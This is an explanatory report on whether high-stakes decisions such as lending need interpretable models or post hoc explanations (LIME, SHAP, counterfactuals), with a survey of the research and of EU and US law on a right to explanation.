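The two-layer additive model sorts the inputs into groups, such as those about late payments. A small model scores each group, and another combines the scores. The two-layer model had the highest AUC, but the AUCs are uncertain by about 0.02 to 0.03, so the models roughly tied, except for the random forest, which did worse. A tie is enough for Rudin's argument, which requires only that the black boxes do no better than interpretable models.

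Even smaller models did about as well. A seven-leaf decision tree, which an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds, had an accuracy of about 72%. A GAM with 11 inputs and no pair terms had an AUC of 0.790.

These models reached similar results in different ways. When the researchers scrambled the values of an input called ExternalRiskEstimate, the boosted trees' loss (a measure of error) rose by 18%, but the two-layer model's rose by 1%. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit that applicants were using raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% and did not change the two-layer model's. An applicant could therefore get a true explanation of one model's score, while an equally accurate model would have relied on other facts about her.

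This is only one data set, and it favors Rudin's argument because experts had already turned raw credit histories into 23 meaningful columns, doing much of the work that a complex model might otherwise do. Comparisons across many data sets better show how often simple models perform as well as complex ones.

### Why many good models should include a simple one

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same murder differently. He used it to criticise statisticians who took one well-fitting formula as a true picture of nature. Rudin argues that the effect also undermines Breiman's Occam dilemma, because a large and varied set of good models is likely to include some that people can understand.

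Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose loss is at most L(f*) + θ, where θ is the margin. For example, if loss is the error rate and f* is wrong 27% of the time, the set for θ = 0.01 contains every model in F that is wrong at most 28% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

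Their argument for simple models assumes that every good complex model is within a distance δ of some simple one, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The Rashomon set's 2δ-packing number, B, is the largest number of models that can be chosen from the set so that every two are more than 2δ apart. Each chosen model has a simple model within δ of it, and no two can share the same one, because they would then be at most 2δ apart. So there are at least B different simple models close to good complex ones.

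The simple models also need to be accurate. Semenova and colleagues assume that if two models' outputs are δ apart, their losses differ by at most Kδ for some constant K, so a small change in outputs causes only a small change in loss. The simple models' losses are then at most θ + Kδ above the best. To guarantee that they fall within the original margin θ, the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain every model within δ of each chosen model.

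A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose complex models can use any weight, while simple ones, like scoring systems, must use whole numbers. Every weight is within 0.5 of a whole number, so δ is 0.5. If all weights from 2.4 to 5.6 predict about equally well, we can choose 2.9, 4.0 and 5.1, which are more than 1 apart. All weights within 0.5 of these three also fall between 2.4 and 5.6, and they include the whole numbers 3, 4 and 5, so there are at least three good simple models. If only weights from 2.3 to 2.7 predict well, there are no good simple models, because that range contains no whole number.

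The proof is sound, but developers can rarely check its conditions on real data. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms as an indirect test. If they all perform about equally well, as most did on the FICO data, the Rashomon set may be large and an interpretable model is worth searching for. Hoadley had seen a similar pattern at Fair, Isaac, where models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on the test data. Breiman called that company's success with interpretable models an exception, but Rudin replies that it is the norm.

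### From noise to simpler models

If developers knew when Rashomon sets are large, they would know where to expect good simple models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisier outcomes lead to larger Rashomon ratios. Outcomes are noisy when, for example, two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one later loses a job, which no model can predict from the files.

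Noise makes it harder to tell good models from those that do well by chance. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases and noise then randomly flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26%. The variance of its errors, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. On a sample of 1,000 cases, the typical random error in the measured rate rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. Training selects a model that does well on the sample, so this extra variation makes it more likely to select one that did well by chance. The risk is greater for a more flexible class of models because it contains more candidates that could do so.

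The analyst then sees a model do well on the training data but badly on the validation data, and so chooses a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets, the CART trees that did best in validation were shallower. Simpler classes also tend to contain a larger share of good models, since allowing deeper trees adds many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers found this pattern in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. If the simpler class has a large Rashomon set, the packing argument applies again and may lead to an even simpler model.

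Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The effect of noise also depends on the amount of data. In their formula for the gap between training and test error, the noise term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so with 100 times as many cases it is about a tenth as large if nothing else changes. A lender with 10 million records may have enough data to learn a complicated pattern that noise could hide in a hospital's 10,000 records.

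In these proofs, a model is "simpler" if it comes from a smaller class. A decision tree with eight levels is simpler than one with twelve, but it can have 256 endings, too many for most people to take in. Whether the simpler models are also readable depends on the class the developer starts with.

### When correlated inputs make the curves ambiguous

Critics also question how much people can learn from an additive model's curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that different sets of curves can produce almost the same predictions. In the extreme case of two identical inputs, the model can assign the whole effect to either one or split it between them without changing its predictions. A milder form of the problem occurs when a function of one input is close to a sum of functions of the others. The model can then add that function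 to the first input's curve and subtract the functions in the sum from the other inputs' curves with little effect on the predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew that inputs 1, 5 and 6 directly affected the outcome. A model using those three had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced input 5 with input 3, which affected the outcome only through other inputs, the error was 0.539. The difference was about as large as the random variation between runs. Someone who saw only the second model's curves could easily conclude that input 3 had a direct effect.

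The same ambiguity can hide a proxy. Suppose that in a loan file, postcode and length of residence are both correlated with race and with each other. A reviewer might see a nearly flat curve for postcode and decide the model is harmless, although the curve for length of residence carries the same information. The curves still describe exactly how the model calculates its score, which is more than a post hoc explanation can guarantee. But they don't show what the model would do if the developer removed a column and retrained it, and Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves would change. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one.

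### The work of building interpretable models

Rudin accepts that a good interpretable model usually takes more work than a black box. Developers have to solve harder optimisation problems and learn enough about the field to know what its experts would understand. Many organisations have no analysts with this training. She argues that in high-stakes decisions, the extra analyst and computer time costs less than a flawed model.

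New software has made interpretable models easier to develop. Users are seldom satisfied with the first model they see, because they can spot its flaws. Until recently, each objection meant setting up and solving a new problem. The TreeFARMS algorithm instead lists all the near-best small decision trees for a data set, usually within minutes. An expert can then look through them for one that is fairer or that fits what is known about the field.

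Commercial incentives are harder to change. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use a three-line rule for free. Keeping a model secret also makes its mistakes hard to investigate. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

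Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would need a definition of "equally well", since the margins of error in the FICO comparison were larger than most of the differences between models. A seller could also put little effort into the interpretable alternative and report a poor result. Rudin expects the threat of public criticism to discourage this, but that would work only if outsiders had the data to build a better interpretable model.

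### Images, text and finished black boxes

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy mainly to noisy problems in which each column of data means something. Images are different because the outcome involves almost no chance (a picture of a chair always contains a chair) and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Text is similar in that respect. Complex neural networks dominate both fields, and the argument from noise gives no reason to expect a scoring system or a small tree to match them. Rudin thinks developers can still build some interpretability into image models, for example by having the models compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples, but this is a much looser standard than a formula that fits on a card.

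Rudin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that try to imitate a black box. Once a developer has trained a black box, its output for any file is fixed, so the outputs contain no noise. A simple model has to reproduce every complication in those outputs to match the black box exactly. A simple model trained on real outcomes only has to predict them as well as the black box does, and can do so while disagreeing with it about many individual people. A bank may therefore find it easier to replace its black box with an interpretable model than to use one to explain the black box accurately.

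## The case for explaining a black box after training

With post hoc explanations, a bank could keep its most accurate model and work out afterwards which facts about an applicant affected her score. Many post hoc methods work on any kind of model, so the bank could replace its model and explain the new one in the same way. The approach is worthwhile only if the black box predicts better than an interpretable model would and the explanations describe it accurately enough to be useful.

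### DARPA's programme and its chart

The best-known picture of a conflict between accuracy and explainability comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant for people such as intelligence analysts, who get recommendations from systems that search huge collections of images and video (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). These systems raise many false alarms, so an analyst needs to know why a system picked out a particular item.

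The chart plots families of methods by performance and explainability. Deep neural networks have the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees are at the opposite end. The chart was not based on data. Gunning and Aha call it "notional", and the same word appears on the explainability axis of a slide that DARPA showed at an industry day. Rudin, who later called the chart "phony baloney" in her slides, points out that neither axis has a scale. She also asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep-learning model from 2018.

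The chart may still be roughly right about the tasks that interested DARPA, such as searching images and video, but it is a mistake to assume it holds for loan data without testing it.

DARPA funded post hoc explanation alongside work on interpretable models and on neural networks that learn features people can recognise. Its post hoc strategy, "model induction", meant experimenting with a finished black box to infer a simpler model of it. Gunning and Aha give LIME as an example.

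### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight if you examine a small enough piece of it. To explain why a model gave one loan applicant a high risk score, LIME does the following:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of her file, with different incomes, debts and so on.
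2. It runs each copy through the black box and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from her real file and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It selects a few inputs and fits a linear formula to the black box's scores, so that copies with larger weights count for more.
5. It presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

If σ is 1, a copy at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02. The formula therefore describes how the model treats people much like her and may be badly wrong about everyone else.

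In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π is the set of weights, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. This resembles the formula for finding a small interpretable model, except that g has to match the black box's scores instead of what really happened to past borrowers.

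Ribeiro and colleagues showed how this can expose a fault that can't be seen in test scores. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test posts had the same pattern, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem. LIME might also have revealed what the pneumonia network had learned about asthma.

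### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 0.30. For one applicant, the prediction is 0.40 if only her income is known, 0.50 if only her postcode is known, and 0.70 if both are. How much of the extra 0.40 comes from her income depends on which input comes first, so SHAP averages over every order:

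| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income therefore gets 0.15 and postcode gets 0.25, which add up to 0.40. The general formula for input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include j, v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and the sum covers every such set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so software usually takes a sample of them or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

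Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division satisfies three conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input must have a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third condition.

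The proof does not define what makes an input "unknown". Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP averages the output over values that the missing inputs might take. It can use values typical of people who share the applicant's known inputs, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition, or values from the whole population, a common approximation that is easier to calculate.

How SHAP fills in missing values matters when one input is a proxy for another. For example, a model that uses only income might give an applicant a risk of 0.70, compared with an average of 0.30. If people in her postcode tend to be poor, knowing only her postcode might raise the expected prediction to 0.50. Lundberg and Lee's definition then attributes 0.30 of the extra 0.40 to income and 0.10 to postcode, although the model never uses postcode. If SHAP instead draws the missing values from the whole population, postcode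 correctly gets zero. But with more complicated models, SHAP must then run them on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a tiny income in the richest district, where the models' outputs may be unreliable. A reviewer who doesn't know which version produced a chart could easily misread it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's file that would have changed the decision about them. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed these explanations in 2017. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports that they have since become the standard way to help people understand decisions about themselves. To produce one, a program searches for the file most similar to the applicant's that gets a different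 decision. The program only needs to run the model, so the method takes little computation and the owner can keep the model secret.

Under the lending formula from the start of the report, an applicant with two missed payments and debts worth half her income had a 40% risk of default. If the lender refuses anyone above 30%, two counterfactuals are true of her. Her risk would have been 23% with one missed payment instead of two, and just under 30% with debts worth 27% of her income. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the developer compares a missed payment with a percentage point of debt. She can act only on her debts, since she cannot undo a missed payment.

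Counterfactuals also leave out every input that didn't need to change. If a model adds ten points to the risk score of everyone in her postcode, the program may report only that she needed a higher income. That would be true and useful to her, but it would not reveal the penalty on her neighbourhood.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used this idea to test fidelity in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They converted each method's explanations into one curve per input, added the curves up, and checked how closely the total matched the black box's outputs on unseen cases. They used 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones, with four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks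 and support vector machines.

Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested two methods that produce curves directly. Partial dependence sets one input to the same value for everybody and averages the model's outputs, then repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects adds up the small changes in output across narrow ranges of an input. The table shows what share of the variation in the black boxes' outputs each method reproduced on the real datasets. The last column shows the results after Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to best fit the black box.

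| Method | Curves as given | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

LIME improved most because it tends to get the shape of an effect right but understate its size. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method did worse than guessing the model's average output, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain.

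SHAP's lead depended on correlations between inputs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, partial dependence gives the best possible summary using a sum of single-input curves. On the five synthetic datasets with independent inputs, SHAP was worse by 0.005. On the real datasets, where inputs were correlated, SHAP was ahead by 0.096 on average and did better on 12 of the 13. Strong correlation can make partial dependence much less accurate because the method combines input values that seldom occur together. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, its curves reproduced about 90% of the variation in the tree ensembles' outputs but only 54% to 62% for the neural network and the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the choice of method matters less than how strongly the inputs depend on each other. Loan files are among the harder cases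 because income, debts and postcode are usually related.

Selbæk and Hammer also compared how well the models predicted real outcomes. On the eight real datasets with a yes-or-no target, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM and 0.895 for a predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations. They think these results count somewhat against Rudin's argument, because an organisation could keep the black box's extra accuracy and still learn almost as much from the explanations as from the GAM.

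The same figures can also be read less favourably. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, and single-input curves cannot show interactions. A bank that explained its black box with such curves would be describing roughly what a GAM could have learned and leaving out whatever made the black box more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer's GAM also had no pairwise terms, and adding them might have narrowed the gap. They used datasets on subjects such as wine, spam and heart disease, but dropped the one credit dataset because most of its columns had only two possible values, which makes it hard to tell one set of curves from another.

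### Whether an imperfect explanation is still an explanation

Rudin objects to post hoc methods on grounds that do not depend on any particular test. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same model in a simpler form, so the bank could discard the black box. An explanation that differs from the black box must be wrong about some cases, and users cannot tell which. Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that complete fidelity is often impossible, so they aimed only for fidelity near the case being explained.

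Rudin thinks a more important problem is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in US data. A rule based on race could reproduce many of its predictions, and a defendant might then hear that he got a high score because he is black, although the model never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they describe patterns in the outputs rather than how the model calculated them.

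Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that tools like LIME work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that this makes them worthless. He compares them to simplified models in science. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but a student who learns the law understands something true about why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear formula can help in the same way, by ignoring most of the model's complexity so that people can see which few inputs made a difference.

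The comparison works best when people know the limits of the simplification. Physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, but a loan officer reading a LIME chart usually doesn't know whether the formula fits this applicant. LIME can measure the fit, and the software could report it. Fleisher himself says that a bank hasn't really justified a refusal if it blames low income when the decision was based on something else. His defence is therefore stronger for a developer looking for faults, who can check a suspicion by other means, than for an applicant who gets one chart and has to trust it.

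Rudin's argument mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they don't imitate the model. Each one describes what the model does with one altered file, and anyone allowed to run the model can confirm it. They can be checked this way because they cover very little of the model's behaviour.

### Why methods disagree

Selbæk and Hammer cite research by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often disagree about which inputs drive a prediction. Two methods that disagree can both be right. Suppose a model's risk score falls as income rises to $50,000 and then stays level. For an applicant who earns $100,000, LIME with a small neighbourhood would give income no weight, because a slightly higher or lower income would not change her score. SHAP would show that her income lowered her score, because it compares her with the average applicant. If a bank shows her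 only one of these explanations, she may not realise whether it describes the effect of a small change in her income or a comparison with the average applicant.

Other disagreements come from the methods themselves. LIME generates its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Two people with almost identical files and the same prediction can also get very different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) considers this an unavoidable result of using a simple model to approximate a complex one. That seems too strong for the variation caused by random sampling, which more copies would reduce, although they would not settle how large the neighbourhood should be.

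Researchers also disagree on which method has the highest fidelity. LIME scored higher than SHAP in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the reverse of Selbæk and Hammer's ranking. LIME also scored higher on a neural network in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), with a fidelity of 0.984 to SHAP's 0.839 when each method was tested on the three inputs it ranked highest. These studies defined fidelity differently. For the 2021 benchmark, for instance, researchers had to train an extra classifier on SHAP's totals before they could score SHAP.

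Some common measures of explanation quality are unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures, including their own, still rated the originals higher. Three, including their own, did so at least 95% of the time. But two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs rated the original higher only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Another, infidelity, did well when noise was added but usually rated an explanation with shuffled values above the original. A company could report good scores on measures like these for explanations that are wrong.

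### Explanations that hide discrimination

An explanation can also be designed to mislead. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate by race while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that look harmless. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair through its explanations. In Rudin's example, an explanation wrongly suggests that a model uses race, whereas these explanations hide discrimination and so protect the organisation that produces them.

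These results matter most when the organisation that runs a model also supplies the explanations, as a bank or employer normally would. A regulator that accepted an innocent-looking chart as evidence of fairness would be relying on the party it was supposed to check. An auditor could still find a gap in refusal rates despite this kind of deception, because counting refusals does not require the explanations.

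### Whether explanations can show that a decision was wrong

Even an accurate explanation may not help someone overturn a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examined what a person could prove with counterfactuals, LIME or Anchors (a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision almost never changes). They count a loan refusal as wrong if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender uses, is above the lender's own threshold.

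Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved a rejected applicant if her income had been $100 higher. She argues that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems backwards to her. If she is right and LIME's formula fits the model well enough, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some applications similar to hers. But they may be right for hers, or wrong by too little to change the decision.

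Freiesleben and colleagues prove that in such cases, an applicant with correct intuitions can infer an error somewhere nearby, but they also give examples where the decision about her was right. Since most models make errors somewhere, this is weak evidence. Their theorems do not cover SHAP. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues more generally that with both LIME and SHAP, a person who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation made by a different system, and the model's decision may not depend on it.

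Other evidence could justify a reversal. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she could produce early drafts, which the software did not analyze. A loan applicant could show that the bank had recorded someone else's debt in her file and that the model approves her application once the error is corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues also suggest training many models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point. If 60 of 100 equally good models refuse the applicant and 40 approve her, there is at least a 40% chance that a model picked at random is wrong about her, because at least 40 must be wrong whichever decision is correct. This assumes that her recorded data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

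Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about using counterfactuals to find errors in data or computation, because the program selects which change to report and may leave out the faulty entry. They propose letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. The applicant with the wrong debt on her file could then enter the correct amount and see whether the decision changes, provided the bank had shown her the file.

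## The case that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that an organisation owes reasons to the people it judges, even if a model that cannot supply reasons would make fewer mistakes. They regard giving reasons as part of treating people fairly, so more accurate predictions don't make up for a bank's failure to give them. An explanation that helps the bank's engineers find faults may not give an applicant the reasons she is owed.

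*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the example of teachers in Washington, D.C. As part of a school reform that began in 2009, the city introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in the city, asked how it could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Even if an audit had found the ratings accurate on average, a dismissed teacher would not have known whether her own rating was right or what she could have done to keep her job.

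### Four grounds for giving reasons

Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and hold decision-makers to account. This interest matters most in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid. Someone who dislikes a restaurant's booking policy can eat elsewhere, but few people can do without work, credit or the courts.

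One argument for giving people reasons is that reasons help them contest errors. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information she can use to demand that the organisation revoke its decision. Providing this information is harder when a model only advises an official, because the person also needs to know how the official interpreted the advice.

A refusal can be mistaken even when the organisation follows its own rules. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least an 85% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 70% chance. The bank refuses them all, although about 70 would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues would call those 70 refusals "normatively" incorrect, since the bank wants to lend to people who repay, but "epistemically" correct, since the bank applied its threshold properly to the facts it had. An applicant could overturn such a refusal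 only with new evidence about herself or an argument against the threshold.

Another argument is that people need to know what to change to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse. Unlike someone contesting a decision, a person seeking recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to qualify next time. Advice to pay off a credit card may help her, but it won't help someone whose card debt is a clerical mistake. Vredenburgh adds that people often need to know the rules long before anyone judges them, because qualifications can take years to earn. A lender may object that applicants who know the rules will game them by changing whatever the model measures without becoming more likely to repay. This risk is a reason to choose inputs that are hard to fake, but it may also limit how much a lender can safely reveal.

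Accountability covers the rule itself as well as how it is applied to one person. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible, according to MINT Research's summary of his work. Vredenburgh would require causal explanations of how the rules produce decisions and normative explanations of the reasons in favour of the rules. In Washington, that would mean explaining how IMPACT calculated a rating and why the city thought this was a good measure of teaching. Few teachers could assess the answers alone, so she also proposes that experts explain the system's effects on the population, at no charge to the people affected.

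The remaining ground is respect for the person. An organisation that gives someone reasons treats her as able to understand a decision and respond to it. This ground is the hardest to measure. It applies even when the decision is correct, the rule is fair and she can do nothing to change the result. *Lost in translation*, a legal study of the functions of reason-giving, lists acknowledging people's agency as one of them, alongside due process and better decisions.

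Greater accuracy weakens these grounds to different degrees. If a model never made a mistake, nobody would need to contest its errors. But people would still want to know the reasons for decisions so they could plan, and citizens might still object to what the model predicted or how an office used the prediction. A hospital model that perfectly predicted cost would still be a poor guide to who was ill. Supporters of a right to explanation therefore don't accept a good test score as a substitute for reasons.

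### Knowing the rule and judging it

An applicant can know why a model refused her without being able to tell whether the reason was a good one. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people can't follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people may follow without seeing why they should hold. They argue that laws and technical methods for explaining models deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

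Suppose a lender finds that people who apply between one and four in the morning default more often. It truthfully tells an applicant that the hour she applied lowered her score. The rule is easy to understand, but she can't tell whether the link to default reflects reckless borrowing, night shifts or chance, so she doesn't know whether it was fair to count the hour against her.

People usually settle such questions by intuition. Most would accept missed payments as a reason to refuse a loan, but not hair colour. Selbst and Barocas think intuition works well in obvious cases like these, but machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed. Those patterns may strike people as strange rather than right or wrong.

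They therefore want organisations to document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected. The lender's records might show whether anyone checked if the hour was a proxy for disability or shift work, and how much accuracy the model would lose without it. Documentation can show that developers took care, though careful developers may still choose a bad rule. It is also more useful to a regulator or court than to the applicant, so it does more for accountability than for the other grounds.

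### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

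Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its recitals, the introductory text that helps courts interpret the binding articles, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had such a right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because, according to an automated credit assessment, her finances were too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although its assessment had led the phone company to treat her as a bad risk.

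Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but gave CK nothing more, and the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK then went to court herself. An expert the Vienna court appointed concluded that she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

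The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Complex calculations do not excuse a company from this duty. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her.

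Companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Sending someone a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Another part of Article 15 gives her access to the data so that she can check whether they were correct.

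If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. Companies can therefore no longer decide for themselves that secrecy outweighs the right to an explanation, although an applicant may still never see the disputed information.

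The court did not discuss post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, but an approximation that gives the wrong reasons would seem not to describe what was "actually applied". A counterfactual explanation would be true but incomplete, so it could meet the court's standard without telling CK about the factor she most wanted to challenge.

### Credit, high-risk systems and public bodies in Europe

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, but a bank cannot always avoid it by having an employee approve each score. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the new Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders even less room to avoid explaining themselves. Whenever a credit assessment involves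 automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, a review, and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. These provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies even if a human made the decision, as long as they relied on the system's output.

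Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that consumers refused credit must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. The article also covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The rules for those systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for Annex III uses until December 2027 at the latest.

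A French law passed in 2016 places a more detailed duty on public bodies. A citizen can ask which data an algorithm processed, where the data came from, how much the algorithm contributed to the decision and, where appropriate, how it weighted the facts of her case. The duty applies even when the algorithm only advised an official.

### Notices for refused credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons long before they used machine learning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) recounts that Congress added the requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. A lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send an adverse-action notice stating its "principal reasons". It can't simply report that the applicant's score was too low. A typical reason is that her card balances were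 too high compared with her credit limits.

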